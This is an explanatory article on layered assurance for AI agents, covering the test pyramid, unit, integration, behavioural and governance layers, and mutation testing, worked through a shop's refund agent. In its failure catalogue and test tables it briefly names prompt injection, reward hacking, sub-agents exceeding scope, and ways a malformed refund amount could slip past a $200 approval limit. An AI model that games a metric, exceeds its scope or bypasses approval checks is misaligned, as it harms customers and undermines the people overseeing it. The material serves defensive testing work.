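# Layered assurance for AI systems: combining unit, integration, behavioural and governance evidence

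## What the layers are and where the idea comes from

Layered assurance is a way of justifying trust in an AI system through several kinds of check. Engineers test the system's parts separately and together, and measure what the complete system does on whole tasks. An organisation then uses that evidence and its own rules to decide whether people may use the system. The idea comes from the test pyramid, a rule of thumb in ordinary software engineering. Most of the difficulty of layered assurance comes from the ways AI systems differ from the programs engineers designed the pyramid for.

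### The classical test pyramid

The test pyramid shows how many automated tests of each kind a team should have. Its wide base is unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of code by itself. Above them is a smaller band of integration tests, which check that pieces work together, and at the top are a few end-to-end tests, which use the finished program as a user would. Most people know the pyramid from *Succeeding with Agile*, a 2009 book by the software consultant Mike Cohn, but the idea is somewhat older. According to *Test Pyramid* (2012), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, Cohn first drew it in conversation with Lisa Crispin in 2003–4 and presented it in 2004, and Jason Huggins came up with the same idea independently around 2006.

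*The Forgotten Layer of the Test Automation Pyramid*, Cohn's own short account for Mountain Goat Software, uses the example of a calculator that multiplies or divides two whole numbers. A team could check a dozen multiplications with scripts that type two numbers on the screen, press the button and read the answer. Each script would exercise the same button and display code, and a change to the screen could break all twelve. Cohn advises running the dozen cases directly against the multiplication service beneath the screen, and testing as little as possible through the screen.

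The reasons are effort, speed and ease of locating a fault. Tests through the screen take a lot of work to write, and teams must repair or re-record them whenever the program changes. They also run slowly, which delays every new build. Ease of locating a fault matters most to the programmer who has to fix it. A failing unit test can report a bug on line 47. Cohn concedes that the bug may really be on line 42 or 51, but that is still far more useful than a report of trouble somewhere in the retrieval of member records, which might cover 1,000 lines. Teams often run the layers in order as well. As Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, the tests of one layer start only when every test in the layer below has passed, so the less demanding tests stop most faulty versions before the more demanding ones run.

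The end-to-end tests at the tip of the pyramid are still needed. Bender (2016), in *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?*, points out that because an end-to-end test treats everything between input and output as a black box, it can catch bugs that appear only across the entire system. Google's *Larger Testing* describes such tests as a significant part of the company's defence against risk; the largest of them use several real dependencies and few stand-ins. Teams tend to neglect the middle layer. Google Testing Blog's *fixing test hourglass* (2020) describes the resulting shape, with many unit tests, many end-to-end tests and almost nothing between. *Test Pyramid* treats the high-level tests as a second line of defence. When one of them fails because of a bug, a unit test is also missing, so the programmer should write one that reproduces the bug before fixing it.

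A footnote in the same article says that the pyramid assumes broad tests are slow, expensive and brittle, and that a team whose high-level tests are fast, reliable and easy to change doesn't need lower-level ones. End-to-end tests of AI systems can be expensive, since each run may involve many paid calls to a model, but there is also a stronger case for running more of them. The British Home Office's *Test pyramid*, an engineering standard last updated in October 2025, requires teams to avoid large numbers of end-to-end tests but notes that AI might need more.

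### The parts of an AI system

Most current systems are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot look up an order or retain anything between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and acts on its outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise assigns reasoning to the model and execution, memory, communication and logging to the harness.

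The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness assembles a *prompt* containing standing instructions, the user's request and the history so far. The model returns either text for the user or a request to use a *tool*, a function such as a database query. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the task ends or a limit stops it. Many systems also have *retrieval*, a search step that finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt. Some systems have several agents that hand work to one another in ordinary language.

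*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness further, into eight components. Two of them, sandboxing and permissions, seem similar but can fail independently. A sandbox limits what a process can reach, while permissions determine which actions within those limits need approval. A perfectly isolated agent can still delete files in its workspace without authorisation, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. A tester who treats both as a single "security" component cannot tell which failure the system is vulnerable to.

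The harness also changes how well the model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 coding tasks on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is one success versus six, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also cite stronger evidence from a controlled comparison, in which a single package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model and the same 169 tasks. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, and a change to either requires new evidence.

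The *refund agent*, an invented example of how the parts fit together, is a shop's AI agent that reads policy documents, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its model reads the customer's message and chooses the next step. Its prompt contains the instruction to follow shop policy. Retrieval supplies the relevant passages of that policy, one tool looks up an order, and another pays a refund. The harness runs the loop, keeps a log, and holds any refund above $200 until an employee approves it. That limit has to be in the harness's code because the model might not follow an instruction in the prompt. Gertler and colleagues note, about such instructions generally, that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

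### Why a fixed expected output fails

Suppose a customer writes that a $48 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, which the policy allows. A programmer used to unit tests might save one good reply, "I have refunded $48 to your card", and require every later reply to match it. On the next run, the agent pays the refund and writes, "Sorry about the kettle! Your $48.00 is on its way." This correct reply fails the check because its wording is different. On a third run, the agent repeats the saved sentence word for word without calling the refund tool, and the check passes even though the customer was never refunded.

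It is better to check what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the kettle example, the outcome to check for is one refund of $48 against the right order. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, similarly advise builders of coding agents to check tool calls and file changes, not wording.

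Exact matching can go wrong even with numbers. The grading on the CORE-Bench benchmark penalised an answer of 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, and Anthropic reports a score of 95% after repairs. Those repairs also fixed other faults in the benchmark and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from the matching rule.

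Replies vary because a model normally picks each *token*, a word or piece of a word, at random from a set of likely candidates. Engineers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, but in practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

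This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A server handles requests in batches, which are larger when it is busy, and the batch size can change the order of addition. Occasionally the difference is enough to make a different token the most likely, and the text diverges from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses when the batch size, the number of graphics processors or their version changes.

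Engineers who control the server can remove this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and got 1,000 identical answers. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some optimisation. Even if identical requests always got identical answers, the saved sentence about the kettle would still not be a reliable test, because the next customer will describe the damage in other words and a new model version will phrase its reply differently.

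### Tests and evaluations

A *test* gives a pass or fail on one case, while an *evaluation* gives a score over many cases or runs. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, assigns tests to whatever has one right answer, such as data formats and the interfaces between programs, where a check costs almost nothing. Evaluations suit meaning, reasoning and safety. They cost money because they need repeated model calls and often a judge, either a person or a second language model that scores outputs against a written rubric.

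Confusing the two causes problems in both directions. An agent that handles the kettle request properly nine times in ten will pass a one-run test nine times in ten, and a pass will hide its 10% failure rate. A team that uses a language model to judge whether a refund amount is a valid number pays for a fallible judgement on something that one line of code could settle.

An evaluation can still end in a pass or a fail if someone has decided how to combine the results of its runs. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) distinguish verdicts on a single run from verdicts that aggregate several, and say that how to aggregate depends on the requirement. One violation in any run should fail a system whose replies must follow a fixed data format, but a majority of polite runs may be enough if the requirement is politeness. The refund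 agent should therefore fail if any run breaks the $200 approval limit, while the tone of its apology can be judged by majority.

People in the field use terms loosely. Anthropic defines an evaluation as "a test for an AI system". Mullen and Gunderman use "behavioral evaluations" for checks of single actions, such as whether an agent searched the web before answering, though they also compare these checks to integration tests. Anyone comparing two teams' evidence therefore has to ask what each team ran and how many times.

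### Four layers and their questions

Each layer provides evidence to answer one question about the system. Published models differ in how many layers they have and how they divide them, but these four questions cover the same material.

| Layer | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Is this part right? | Does the approval rule hold a refund of $200.01? |
| Integration | Do the parts fit? | Does the refund tool receive the order number that the lookup tool returned? |
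| Behavioural | What does the whole do? | Over several hundred customer requests, how often does the correct refund reach the correct order? |
| Governance | May it be used? | Who approved this version, on what evidence, and who can withdraw it? |

The **unit layer** checks one part in isolation. It uses exact tests, without a live model, for ordinary code. It uses scored evaluations for parts that contain a model, such as a single prompt, and for parts whose quality is a matter of degree, such as the policy search.

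The **integration layer** checks whether two or more parts work correctly together. Kohl and colleagues quote a textbook definition in which these tests assume that each component has already passed its own tests, so that a failure points to the connection between components. Testers often replace the model with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, to make the result repeatable. They must choose carefully which parts to replace, because a test in which every part is a mock doesn't check any of the real connections.

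The **behavioural layer** measures what the complete system does on whole tasks over many runs. It replaces the end-to-end tests at the top of the classical testing pyramid, and its results are rates rather than single pass-or-fail verdicts.

The **governance layer** has no counterpart in Cohn's picture. It consists of the roles, rules, records, audits and outside reviews used to decide whether a system may be released or kept in use. Even if the agent succeeds 97% of the time, somebody has to decide whether a 3% failure rate is tolerable when it handles the money of a shop's customers, and to answer for that decision.

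### The central difficulty

Checks at the low layers are precise and need few resources, but they reveal little about the whole system. Badagi and colleagues describe a typical case in which a retrieval step returns accurate documents and a model writes sound prose, but the documents do not support the resulting answer. Each part would pass its own check. Checks at the high layers can expose such failures, but they need more resources and make the cause harder to identify. Mullen and Gunderman describe developers who run a large benchmark, see the overall score move by a few percentage points and have no idea why.

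The best measurement of the gap comes from Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of one coding harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, although 50 tasks may be too few to detect a small gain. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every example of lost quality they documented had passed all the project's automated checks.

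Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that conventional unit and integration tests cannot catch regressions of this kind, because the losses arise from how the harness and model interact. Their evidence shows only that this project's existing checks missed them. An integration check with a limit on tool calls might have caught some of the waste. Their suggested explanation for the missing high-level check is more persuasive, namely that running full benchmarks on every change probably costs too much. The busiest of the five harness projects they surveyed averaged 18 releases a week, so running just 50 tasks once per release would take 900 agent runs a week.

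## Choosing a set of layers from the published models

A team that wants layered checks can start from a published model of assurance layers. Software companies and researchers have described several for testers, and AI governance specialists have described others for auditors. The models differ in what they count as a unit, what criterion they use to order the layers, and whether they include governance as a layer. Each of these choices affects which failures a team finds and how early.

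### Models for testers

The AI Assurance Pyramid, which Badagi and colleagues published in May 2026, is the most detailed. It starts at Layer 0, deterministic infrastructure, where testers check the tools' code, the data formats that programs exchange and the structure of each prompt, all without calling a live model. At Layer 1 they evaluate single components, including each prompt together with the model that reads it, the document search, and the *guardrails* (filters that should block unsafe requests and replies). At Layer 2 they evaluate one complete agent and score its *trajectory*, the steps it took, because an agent can reach a right answer by a route that will fail next time. Layer 3 covers several agents working together, and Layer 4 covers business outcomes, such as whether users got what they asked for and whether the replies followed company policy.

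Higher layers cost more and make failures harder to diagnose, as in Cohn's pyramid, so Badagi and colleagues advise teams to catch each failure at the lowest layer they can. In their invented example, a travel assistant starts completing fewer tasks three weeks after a routine model update. The multi-agent tests still pass, but the single-agent tests show the assistant sending wrong dates to a tool. The new model interprets relative dates differently, so the team repairs one prompt.

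Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services keep Cohn's three layers, with components at the base, their interactions in the middle and acceptance tests of the whole agent at the top. They call tests in the lower two layers structural because the tester looks inside the agent by reading its *trace*, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results. In these tests, testers can mock the model with scripted replies and switch to the real model partway through. In one test of a driver assistant, the scripted replies run until the driver asks for winter tyres, and the real model then has to book the appointment. Checking the trace also means testers don't have to judge wording. For example, a request for events in Munich should lead to the same search whether the user writes in English, German or Chinese.

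AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, guidance for the company's cloud customers, adds a layer above end-to-end tests. In a *shadow test*, a new version receives a copy of real users' requests while the old version continues to answer them. Engineers compare the two versions' outputs, and users never see the new ones. An agent that takes actions can still affect users even when its replies are withheld. A shadow copy of the refund agent with a working payment tool would pay every customer a second time, so its engineers would have to disconnect that tool first.

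*Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, a January 2026 post from the payments company Block, instead orders its layers by how much uncertainty the team will tolerate. The base layer covers ordinary code, which testers check with prepared model responses and expect to behave identically every time. In the second layer, testers replay recorded sessions. In the third, they run benchmarks several times and treat a fall in the success rate as a regression. The top layer covers qualities such as whether a summary is good. A language model judges each output three times and the majority score is used, with a fourth round if all three scores differ.

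*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the system itself, instead of the tests, into three parts. The outer system shell contains interfaces, tools and retry logic. Inside it, prompt orchestration assembles the prompts and keeps track of the conversation. The inference core, at the centre, is the model. Classical tests work unchanged on the shell. For orchestration, testers must redefine them, for instance by measuring coverage in kinds of request instead of branches of code. The core needs statistical evaluation. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) uses a similar division into guardrails, orchestration and the surrounding application, and matches six kinds of risk, from factual errors to deliberate misuse, with tests in each part.

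### Models for auditors

The layered audit of language models goes back to *Auditing large language models* (2023), by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, which describes three kinds of audit. The first is a governance audit, which examines the company that builds a model, including its procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit then examines the model's abilities and limits after initial training, before anyone adapts it to a product. Finally, an application audit follows each product built on the model for as long as people use it.

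Mökander and colleagues argue that the three audits give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. Continuous monitoring of a product, for example, depends on a monitoring plan, and verifying that the plan exists requires a governance audit. They also concede that the audits overlap. Training data could belong to the governance audit, because collecting it is an organisational process, or to the model audit, because the model inherits the data's biases.

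Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for the many firms that build products on other companies' models, but left them out of their scheme as too difficult to carry out. This omission matters to most readers who might copy the scheme. The shop that runs the refund agent, for example, is such a firm, so auditors would examine the model's maker, the model and the refund agent, but not how the shop approves a new version.

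*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies building the most capable models carry out audits at the model, system and governance levels. The system level covers the controls around a model, such as access rights, logging, monitoring and incident response. The paper rates each level by its cost, the delay it causes to releases and how quickly its findings go out of date. Model audits rate high on all three, partly because people keep inventing new *jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat a model's safety measures. Governance audits rate low on all three. These ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements.

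Each level also misses something. A system audit can establish whether a company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance audit can find sound policies in a company whose technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

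### The models compared

| Model | Layers, in their published order | What orders them | Live model calls | Place of governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badagi and colleagues | Infrastructure; components; single agent; multi-agent workflow; business outcome | Cost, ease of locating a fault, exact verdicts before scores | From the second layer up | Outside the pyramid, as human review and audit records |
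| Block | Predictable code; recorded sessions; repeated benchmarks; judged quality | Tolerated uncertainty | In the top two layers, and once when recording a session | None |
| Kohl and colleagues | Components; interactions; acceptance | How much of the system runs | Optional in the lower two layers, normal in the third | None |
| AWS | Unit; integration; end-to-end; shadow | Closeness to real use | Mocks where unit tests need repeatability, real services above | A separate practice for approvals |
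| Ma and colleagues | System shell; prompt orchestration; inference core | Part of the system, from most to least predictable | Needed for the core and for judging orchestration | None |
| *Auditing large language models* | Governance; model; application | Supply chain, from the model's maker to products | In model and application audits | First layer, for the model's maker only |
| Gomez and colleagues | Model; system; governance | Where the risk arises | Mainly in model audits | A level of its own |

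### A function, or a prompt with its model

Kohl and colleagues keep the classical definition of a unit as the smallest testable piece of software, at most a few hundred lines of code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise begins its pyramid with single tools. Badagi and colleagues instead treat a prompt and the behaviour it produces in a model as the unit of an AI system.

Suppose the refund agent's prompt includes an instruction to ask for an order number before discussing money. A classical unit test can confirm that the instruction appears in the prompt the harness assembles, but testing whether the model follows it requires running a live model. If the provider updates the model and it then follows the instruction less reliably, the classical test will still pass. Two teams can therefore both report that all their unit tests pass when only one team's tests run the model and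 provide evidence about its behaviour.

A third definition, common in research on AI testing, takes a single input as the unit. Ma and colleagues consider this unit too small, because an application's behaviour depends on a chain of prompts, stored memory and sometimes other agents.

A team can include both functions and prompts if it keeps the two kinds of result separate. *The Agent Testing Pyramid* (@_rchaves_, 2025), an article for the testing company LangWatch, puts all classical software tests at the base and evaluations of prompts and retrieval in a middle layer. Badagi and colleagues make the same distinction between Layers 0 and 1. The four-layer division puts both kinds in the unit layer, so a report on that layer should state how many results came from each.

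### Architecture, uncertainty or scope

Cost, uncertainty and the amount of the system under test usually rise together, as most models assume, but two checks on the refund agent are exceptions. When a refund exceeds $200, the agent might write a short summary of the complaint for the employee who has to approve the refund. Badagi and colleagues would put a check of the summary's quality in Layer 1 because it involves one prompt and one model, while Block would put it at the top because it needs a judge. A tester can also run a complete customer conversation and then count the refunds in the database, which tests the entire system but gives an exact result.

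Layers that follow the architecture make it easy to divide work, since each part of a system tends to have an owner, but they leave the interactions between parts untested. Ma and colleagues describe a formatting error in the shell that causes orchestration to build a wrong prompt, and the model then gives an abnormal answer. The fault is in the shell but shows up in the model's output, and they call for separate tests of the interactions between layers. They also find that AI security research concentrates on the model, with comparatively little work on orchestration, so a team will find fewer ready-made checks for orchestration.

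Scope is the most useful basis for defining the layers, because the parts of the system that run in a check determine which failures it can reveal. Uncertainty is better used to decide how many runs a check needs and who or what should score it.

The published models also differ on when to run checks that call a live AI model. AWS recommends running the full suite on every code change and blocking deployment if any layer fails. Block keeps live models out of its automatic checks because it finds them too expensive, slow and flaky, and runs its benchmarks on demand. Block's policy is cheaper, but a change to a prompt can go unmeasured until somebody runs a benchmark. AWS's policy avoids this but requires many paid model calls. AWS also sells the evaluation services that its guidance recommends.

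### Where governance belongs

None of the five testers' models in the table has a governance layer. Badagi and colleagues discuss human review and audit records in a separate chapter, and AWS has a companion page on approvals. Other frameworks include a governance layer, but its position varies. In *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, it sits in the middle, as software that coordinates identity, policy and records between the company's knowledge systems and its evaluations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) places it at the enterprise level, where directors decide which classes of action are acceptable and how much assurance each class requires. Separate controls allow or block particular actions in real time.

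Governance fits badly at the top of a pyramid, the position for work that comes last and costs the most. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind, and some governance decisions have to come first. A programmer cannot write the $200 approval rule, and a tester cannot check it, until somebody has chosen the limit. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates the jobs more clearly in a four-layer framework, where governance determines what should happen, orchestration what may happen now, evaluation what did happen, and assurance how someone can prove it later. In the shop, managers set the limit, the harness enforces it, testers measure whether the agent stays within it, and the log preserves the proof.

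Governance is therefore better described as surrounding the other layers. But if people see it only as a way to organise other people's evidence, nobody may check whether the governance itself works. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that staff bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, and recommends light checks for minor changes and thorough ones when an agent gains autonomy. Testing an agent would not reveal that staff were skipping the approval step, so governance needs its own place in the list of layers, even though its decisions apply to all the others.

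### How much support the models have

None of the seven models in the table was published with an experiment comparing teams that use it with teams that don't. Kohl and colleagues come closest, with two case studies, the driver assistant and an agent that helps engineers diagnose cloud failures. Tests of the driver assistant ran nearly all of its 136 program statements and the branches between them (96% coverage). This figure covers ordinary code and does not measure how the AI model behaves. Kohl and colleagues report that developers found the causes of failures faster, but they describe their evaluation as qualitative and call for a large comparison of development with and without structural tests. The savings they cite from earlier research, such as a 40% cut in automation costs, concern software test automation in general.

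Block describes one company's practice and gives no figures for the faults its layers caught. @_rchaves_ draws on client work for a company that offers a tool for the top layer of the pyramid. AWS offers guidance without test data. Badagi and colleagues and Ma and colleagues base their arguments on the nature of the systems, and the two audit models are based on established auditing practice. Zhou applied the risk-based framework to one product, an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform.

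This evidence only weakly supports adopting any of the published models whole. It better supports the points on which they agree, such as testing ordinary code exactly and measuring live AI models over repeated runs, because people with different products and interests reached the same conclusions. For everything else, a team has to look at how its own system could fail.

### From a list of failures to a set of layers

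Badagi and colleagues provide a starting list of 15 failures in five groups. They argue that without such a list, engineers test only for the failures they happen to think of. They also call it "structural decoration" to add a layer without linking it to failures.

| Group | Failures | Checks that can detect them |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | *Hallucination*: invented facts. *Grounding failure*: the reply contradicts the documents supplied. *Retrieval failure*: the search returns the wrong documents. | Comparison of replies with the retrieved documents |
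| Reasoning | *Reasoning failure*: a wrong conclusion from correct premises. *Instruction drift*: the agent abandons a constraint partway through. *Trajectory collapse*: steps that are each valid lead to an invalid outcome. | Scoring of the steps as well as the result |
| Safety | *Prompt injection*: malicious input overrides the system's instructions. *Unsafe compliance*: the agent does something that policy forbids. *Reward hacking*: the agent satisfies a metric while defeating its purpose. | Test sets written by people trying to break the system |
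| Coordination | *Context loss*: the system forgets earlier conversation. *Tool misuse*: wrong tool or wrong inputs. *Over-delegation*: sub-agents exceed their scope. *Infinite loops*: the agent retries for ever. | Runs of the complete workflow |
| Random and emergent | *Stochastic inconsistency*: too much variation between runs. *Latent emergence*: unexpected abilities after a model update. | Repeated runs and comparison of model versions |

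Individual failures are more useful than the groups for choosing layers. Badagi and colleagues class tool misuse as a coordination failure and write that no evaluation of single components can detect such failures. Yet their own Layer 1 checks whether a component, tested in isolation, picks the right tool. Block also tests a safeguard against infinite loops at a low level, using a mocked model to check its limit on the number of turns. Inconsistency has no layer of its own, and testing for it requires repeated runs wherever a live model is involved.

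Zhou's rule is to test for each risk in the layer most directly responsible for it. That works until the responsible part looks correct by itself. A safer rule is to use the lowest layer that can actually show the failure, which leads to a short procedure:

1. List the failures that matter, drawing on the 15 above, past incidents and the harm each would do. Describe causes as well as symptoms, because "wrong refund" could have five causes that belong in three layers.
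2. For each failure, work out the smallest set of parts that must run before it can appear, and assign it to the layer that runs those parts.
3. Add a layer only when a failure has no place in the existing ones, and drop any layer to which no failure belongs.

Four failures of the refund agent show how the procedure works. In the first, the policy search retrieves last year's returns policy, and the agent refuses a refund that the current policy allows. Testers can detect this error by running the search alone and scoring its results on questions for which they know the right passages, so the failure belongs in the unit layer.

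In the second, the lookup tool reports prices in cents and the refund tool expects dollars. Each tool passes its own tests, and a format check also passes because both values are numbers. The $48 kettle would become a refund of $4,800, which the harness would hold for an employee, who would probably notice the error. A $1.50 spare part would become a refund of $150 and go through without review. The fault belongs in the integration layer because it appears only when the two tools are used together. A test will find it only if the lookup tool's real result reaches the refund tool, since typing "1.50" into the mocked model's answer would hide it. Whole conversations with a live model are less reliable for finding the fault, because the model might correct the odd price on some runs.

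In the third, a customer repeatedly asks for a refund on a used item that the policy excludes, and the agent gives in after three refusals, which is an example of instruction drift. How often the agent gives in depends on its own earlier replies and on how much of them the harness kept, so the team has to measure the rate over many whole conversations in the behavioural layer. Once the team knows about the problem, a prepared conversation containing three refusals would make a good quick check, but it can't provide the rate because the tester, not the agent, would have written those refusals.

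In the fourth case, an employee raises the approval limit from $200 to $2,000 for a holiday sale, and nobody approves the change or reverses it afterwards. A test that reads the limit from the settings still passes, because the harness correctly holds a refund of $2,000.01. The agent is obeying its rules, but the employee changed one of them without authority. This failure belongs in the governance layer, because the only way to detect it is to keep a record of who may change the limit and regularly compare the settings with that record.

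These four failures justify only four layers. The shop has one agent, so it doesn't need Thoughtworks' multi-agent layer. If the shop later added a second agent for delivery complaints, both agents might compensate the same customer. Badagi and colleagues would create a layer for that failure, while Kohl and colleagues treat each agent as a component and would test the pair in the integration layer. A shadow layer would be worth adding once the team could name a failure that appears only with real requests, such as trouble with customers' photographs of receipts.

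The procedure can place only failures that somebody has thought of, and Badagi and colleagues accept that nobody can list every failure in advance. They recommend deliberately trying to break the system, running open-ended evaluations and checking for new abilities after each model update. When an incident exposes a new failure, the team should work out which layer could have caught it, add the case there, and confirm that the check detects the failure before deploying the fix.

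## Checking each part alone

At the unit layer, exact tests come before scored evaluations of single components because bugs in ordinary code distort the scores. If a bug drops the returns policy from the refund agent's prompt, the evaluation scores will fall, and the team may spend days rewording instructions that did not cause the problem.

### Exact tests without a live model

Most of a harness is ordinary code, which engineers can test as usual. They can also test a prompt exactly by treating it as text. Badagi and colleagues recommend checking that the required sections are present, that the code has filled in every variable and that the prompt fits its length limit. Kohl and colleagues add tests of an agent's memory. One test writes a record and reads it back, and another checks that an attempt to read a different user's records fails.

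Some harness code runs only after the model or an outside service has replied, so testers use mocks to supply the reply immediately and for free. Block uses one mock that returns plain text without requesting a tool, and another that always reports an error. Testers can rarely make a real model fail when they need it to, so mocks are the practical way to test how the harness retries a request and when it stops.

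A mock can also record the calls that code makes to it. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, describe a payment function that may contact the bank up to three times but should retry only after a timeout. The mocked bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A correct function then stops, while a faulty one requests authorisation again. Both report success, so the test must check that the bank received exactly two calls to expose the fault. The refund agent's payment code needs the same kind of check because few customers will report a duplicate refund.

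Testers also have to decide which bad replies a mocked model should return. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a useful list in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, based on 255 bug reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In every report, the failure depended on a particular kind of reply from the model.

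In 62 reports, the model called a real tool but the harness could not handle an argument's value. In 49, the reply did not fit the template the harness expected. Another 12 involved empty replies, and 11 involved tools or argument names that did not exist. In one CrewAI report, the model left out the name of the co-worker it was supposed to question. The harness passed an empty value to the tool, and the user saw a raw Python error. In a Gemini-CLI report, the model wrote a valid message containing backticks, which the command line treated as an instruction to run.

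These counts come from reports that attracted discussion or a proposed fix, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. When developers used the harness to fix bad arguments, they commonly added a check before the tool runs, and such a check is easy to test exactly. Mocks help less with the largest group, 67 reports in which the model ignored an instruction. In 54 of those, the agent continued without an error or warning.

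### The $200 limit as an exact test

To test the refund agent's $200 approval rule, an engineer replaces the model with a mock that sends a refund request and the payment service with a mock that counts payments. The real approval code runs between them.

| What the mocked model returns | Correct response | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of $200.00 | Pay it | 1 |
| A refund of $200.01 | Hold it for an employee | 0 |
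| A refund of $250, which an employee then approves | Hold it, then pay it once | 1 |
| A refund of $250 with an added field, "approved: true" | Hold it, because the model cannot approve refunds | 0 |
| A refund with no amount | Reject it and return an error to the model | 0 |
| A refund of minus $50 | Reject it and return an error to the model | 0 |
| An amount written as text, "1,250.00" | Reject it and return an error to the model | 0 |
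| A call to "refund_customer", a tool that does not exist | Reject it and return an error to the model | 0 |
| An empty reply | Retry up to a fixed limit, then pass the case to an employee | 0 |

The amount written as text can bypass the refund limit. When JavaScript compares the text "1,250.00" with the number 200, it first converts the text to a special value meaning "not a number", and any greater-than comparison with that value is false. Code that holds a refund only when the amount is greater than 200 would let this one through, and a payment service that accepts commas would pay $1,250. The harness should check that the amount is a positive number before comparing it with the limit.

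Cases above the limit matter because a team that tests only permitted refunds won't notice if someone deletes the rule. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, measured how often tests miss this kind of fault by making small, deliberate changes to ten multi-agent systems. In one system, for example, an airline's question-answering agent must not change seat bookings. The researchers compared three test suites that imitated common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and tests of task success. These suites detected only 19–28% of the detectable changes that removed a restriction, and 40–56% of those that allowed an agent to make a forbidden call.

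A fourth suite, which tried every forbidden call directly, detected all of them. That result was guaranteed, because the researchers counted a change as detectable only if one of that suite's cases could reveal it. They ran whole workflows with a live model, so the percentages may not carry over to unit tests. But in unit tests too, removing a restriction breaks nothing that users normally ask for, so testers have to try the forbidden action on purpose.

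### How much of the code the tests check

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, so each "if" has to come out both true and false. A minimal version of the approval rule shows the difference:

```
status = "paid"
if amount > 200:
    status = "held"
```

A single test with a $250 refund runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 50% because the condition is never false. Adding a test with a $48 refund raises branch coverage to 100%.

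Both measures count code that runs, even if no test checks the result. The *mutation score* measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the code, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the share of faulty copies that make at least one test fail.

Suppose four copies of the approval rule each contain one fault: ">" becomes "<", ">" becomes ">=", 200 becomes 201, or the line that sets the status to "held" is missing. The $250 and $48 tests detect the reversed comparison and the missing line but not the other two faults, so the mutation score is 50% despite full coverage. Adding tests at $200.00 and $200.01 raises it to 100%.

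*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) applied all three measures to ten popular open-source agents. It concentrated on harness code that depends on the model's output. A statement belongs to this code if it uses a value that came from a model call, or if such a value determines whether it runs. The connection can pass through any number of other statements, and the researchers wrote an analysis program to trace it. In the refund agent, the approval rule would count because the amount comes from the model's request, but code that loads the shop's settings would not.

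This code made up 22% of the agents' lines on average but 32% of their branches, probably because harnesses often use model output to decide what to do next. The projects' own tests ran an average of 44.27% of its lines and 41.18% of its branches. The average mutation score was 33.60%, which means the tests missed about two-thirds of the faults deliberately added to the code. Some of those faults were in code that no test ran, and others were in code that the tests ran without failing.

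| Agent | Tests in the project | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 595 | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 489 | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
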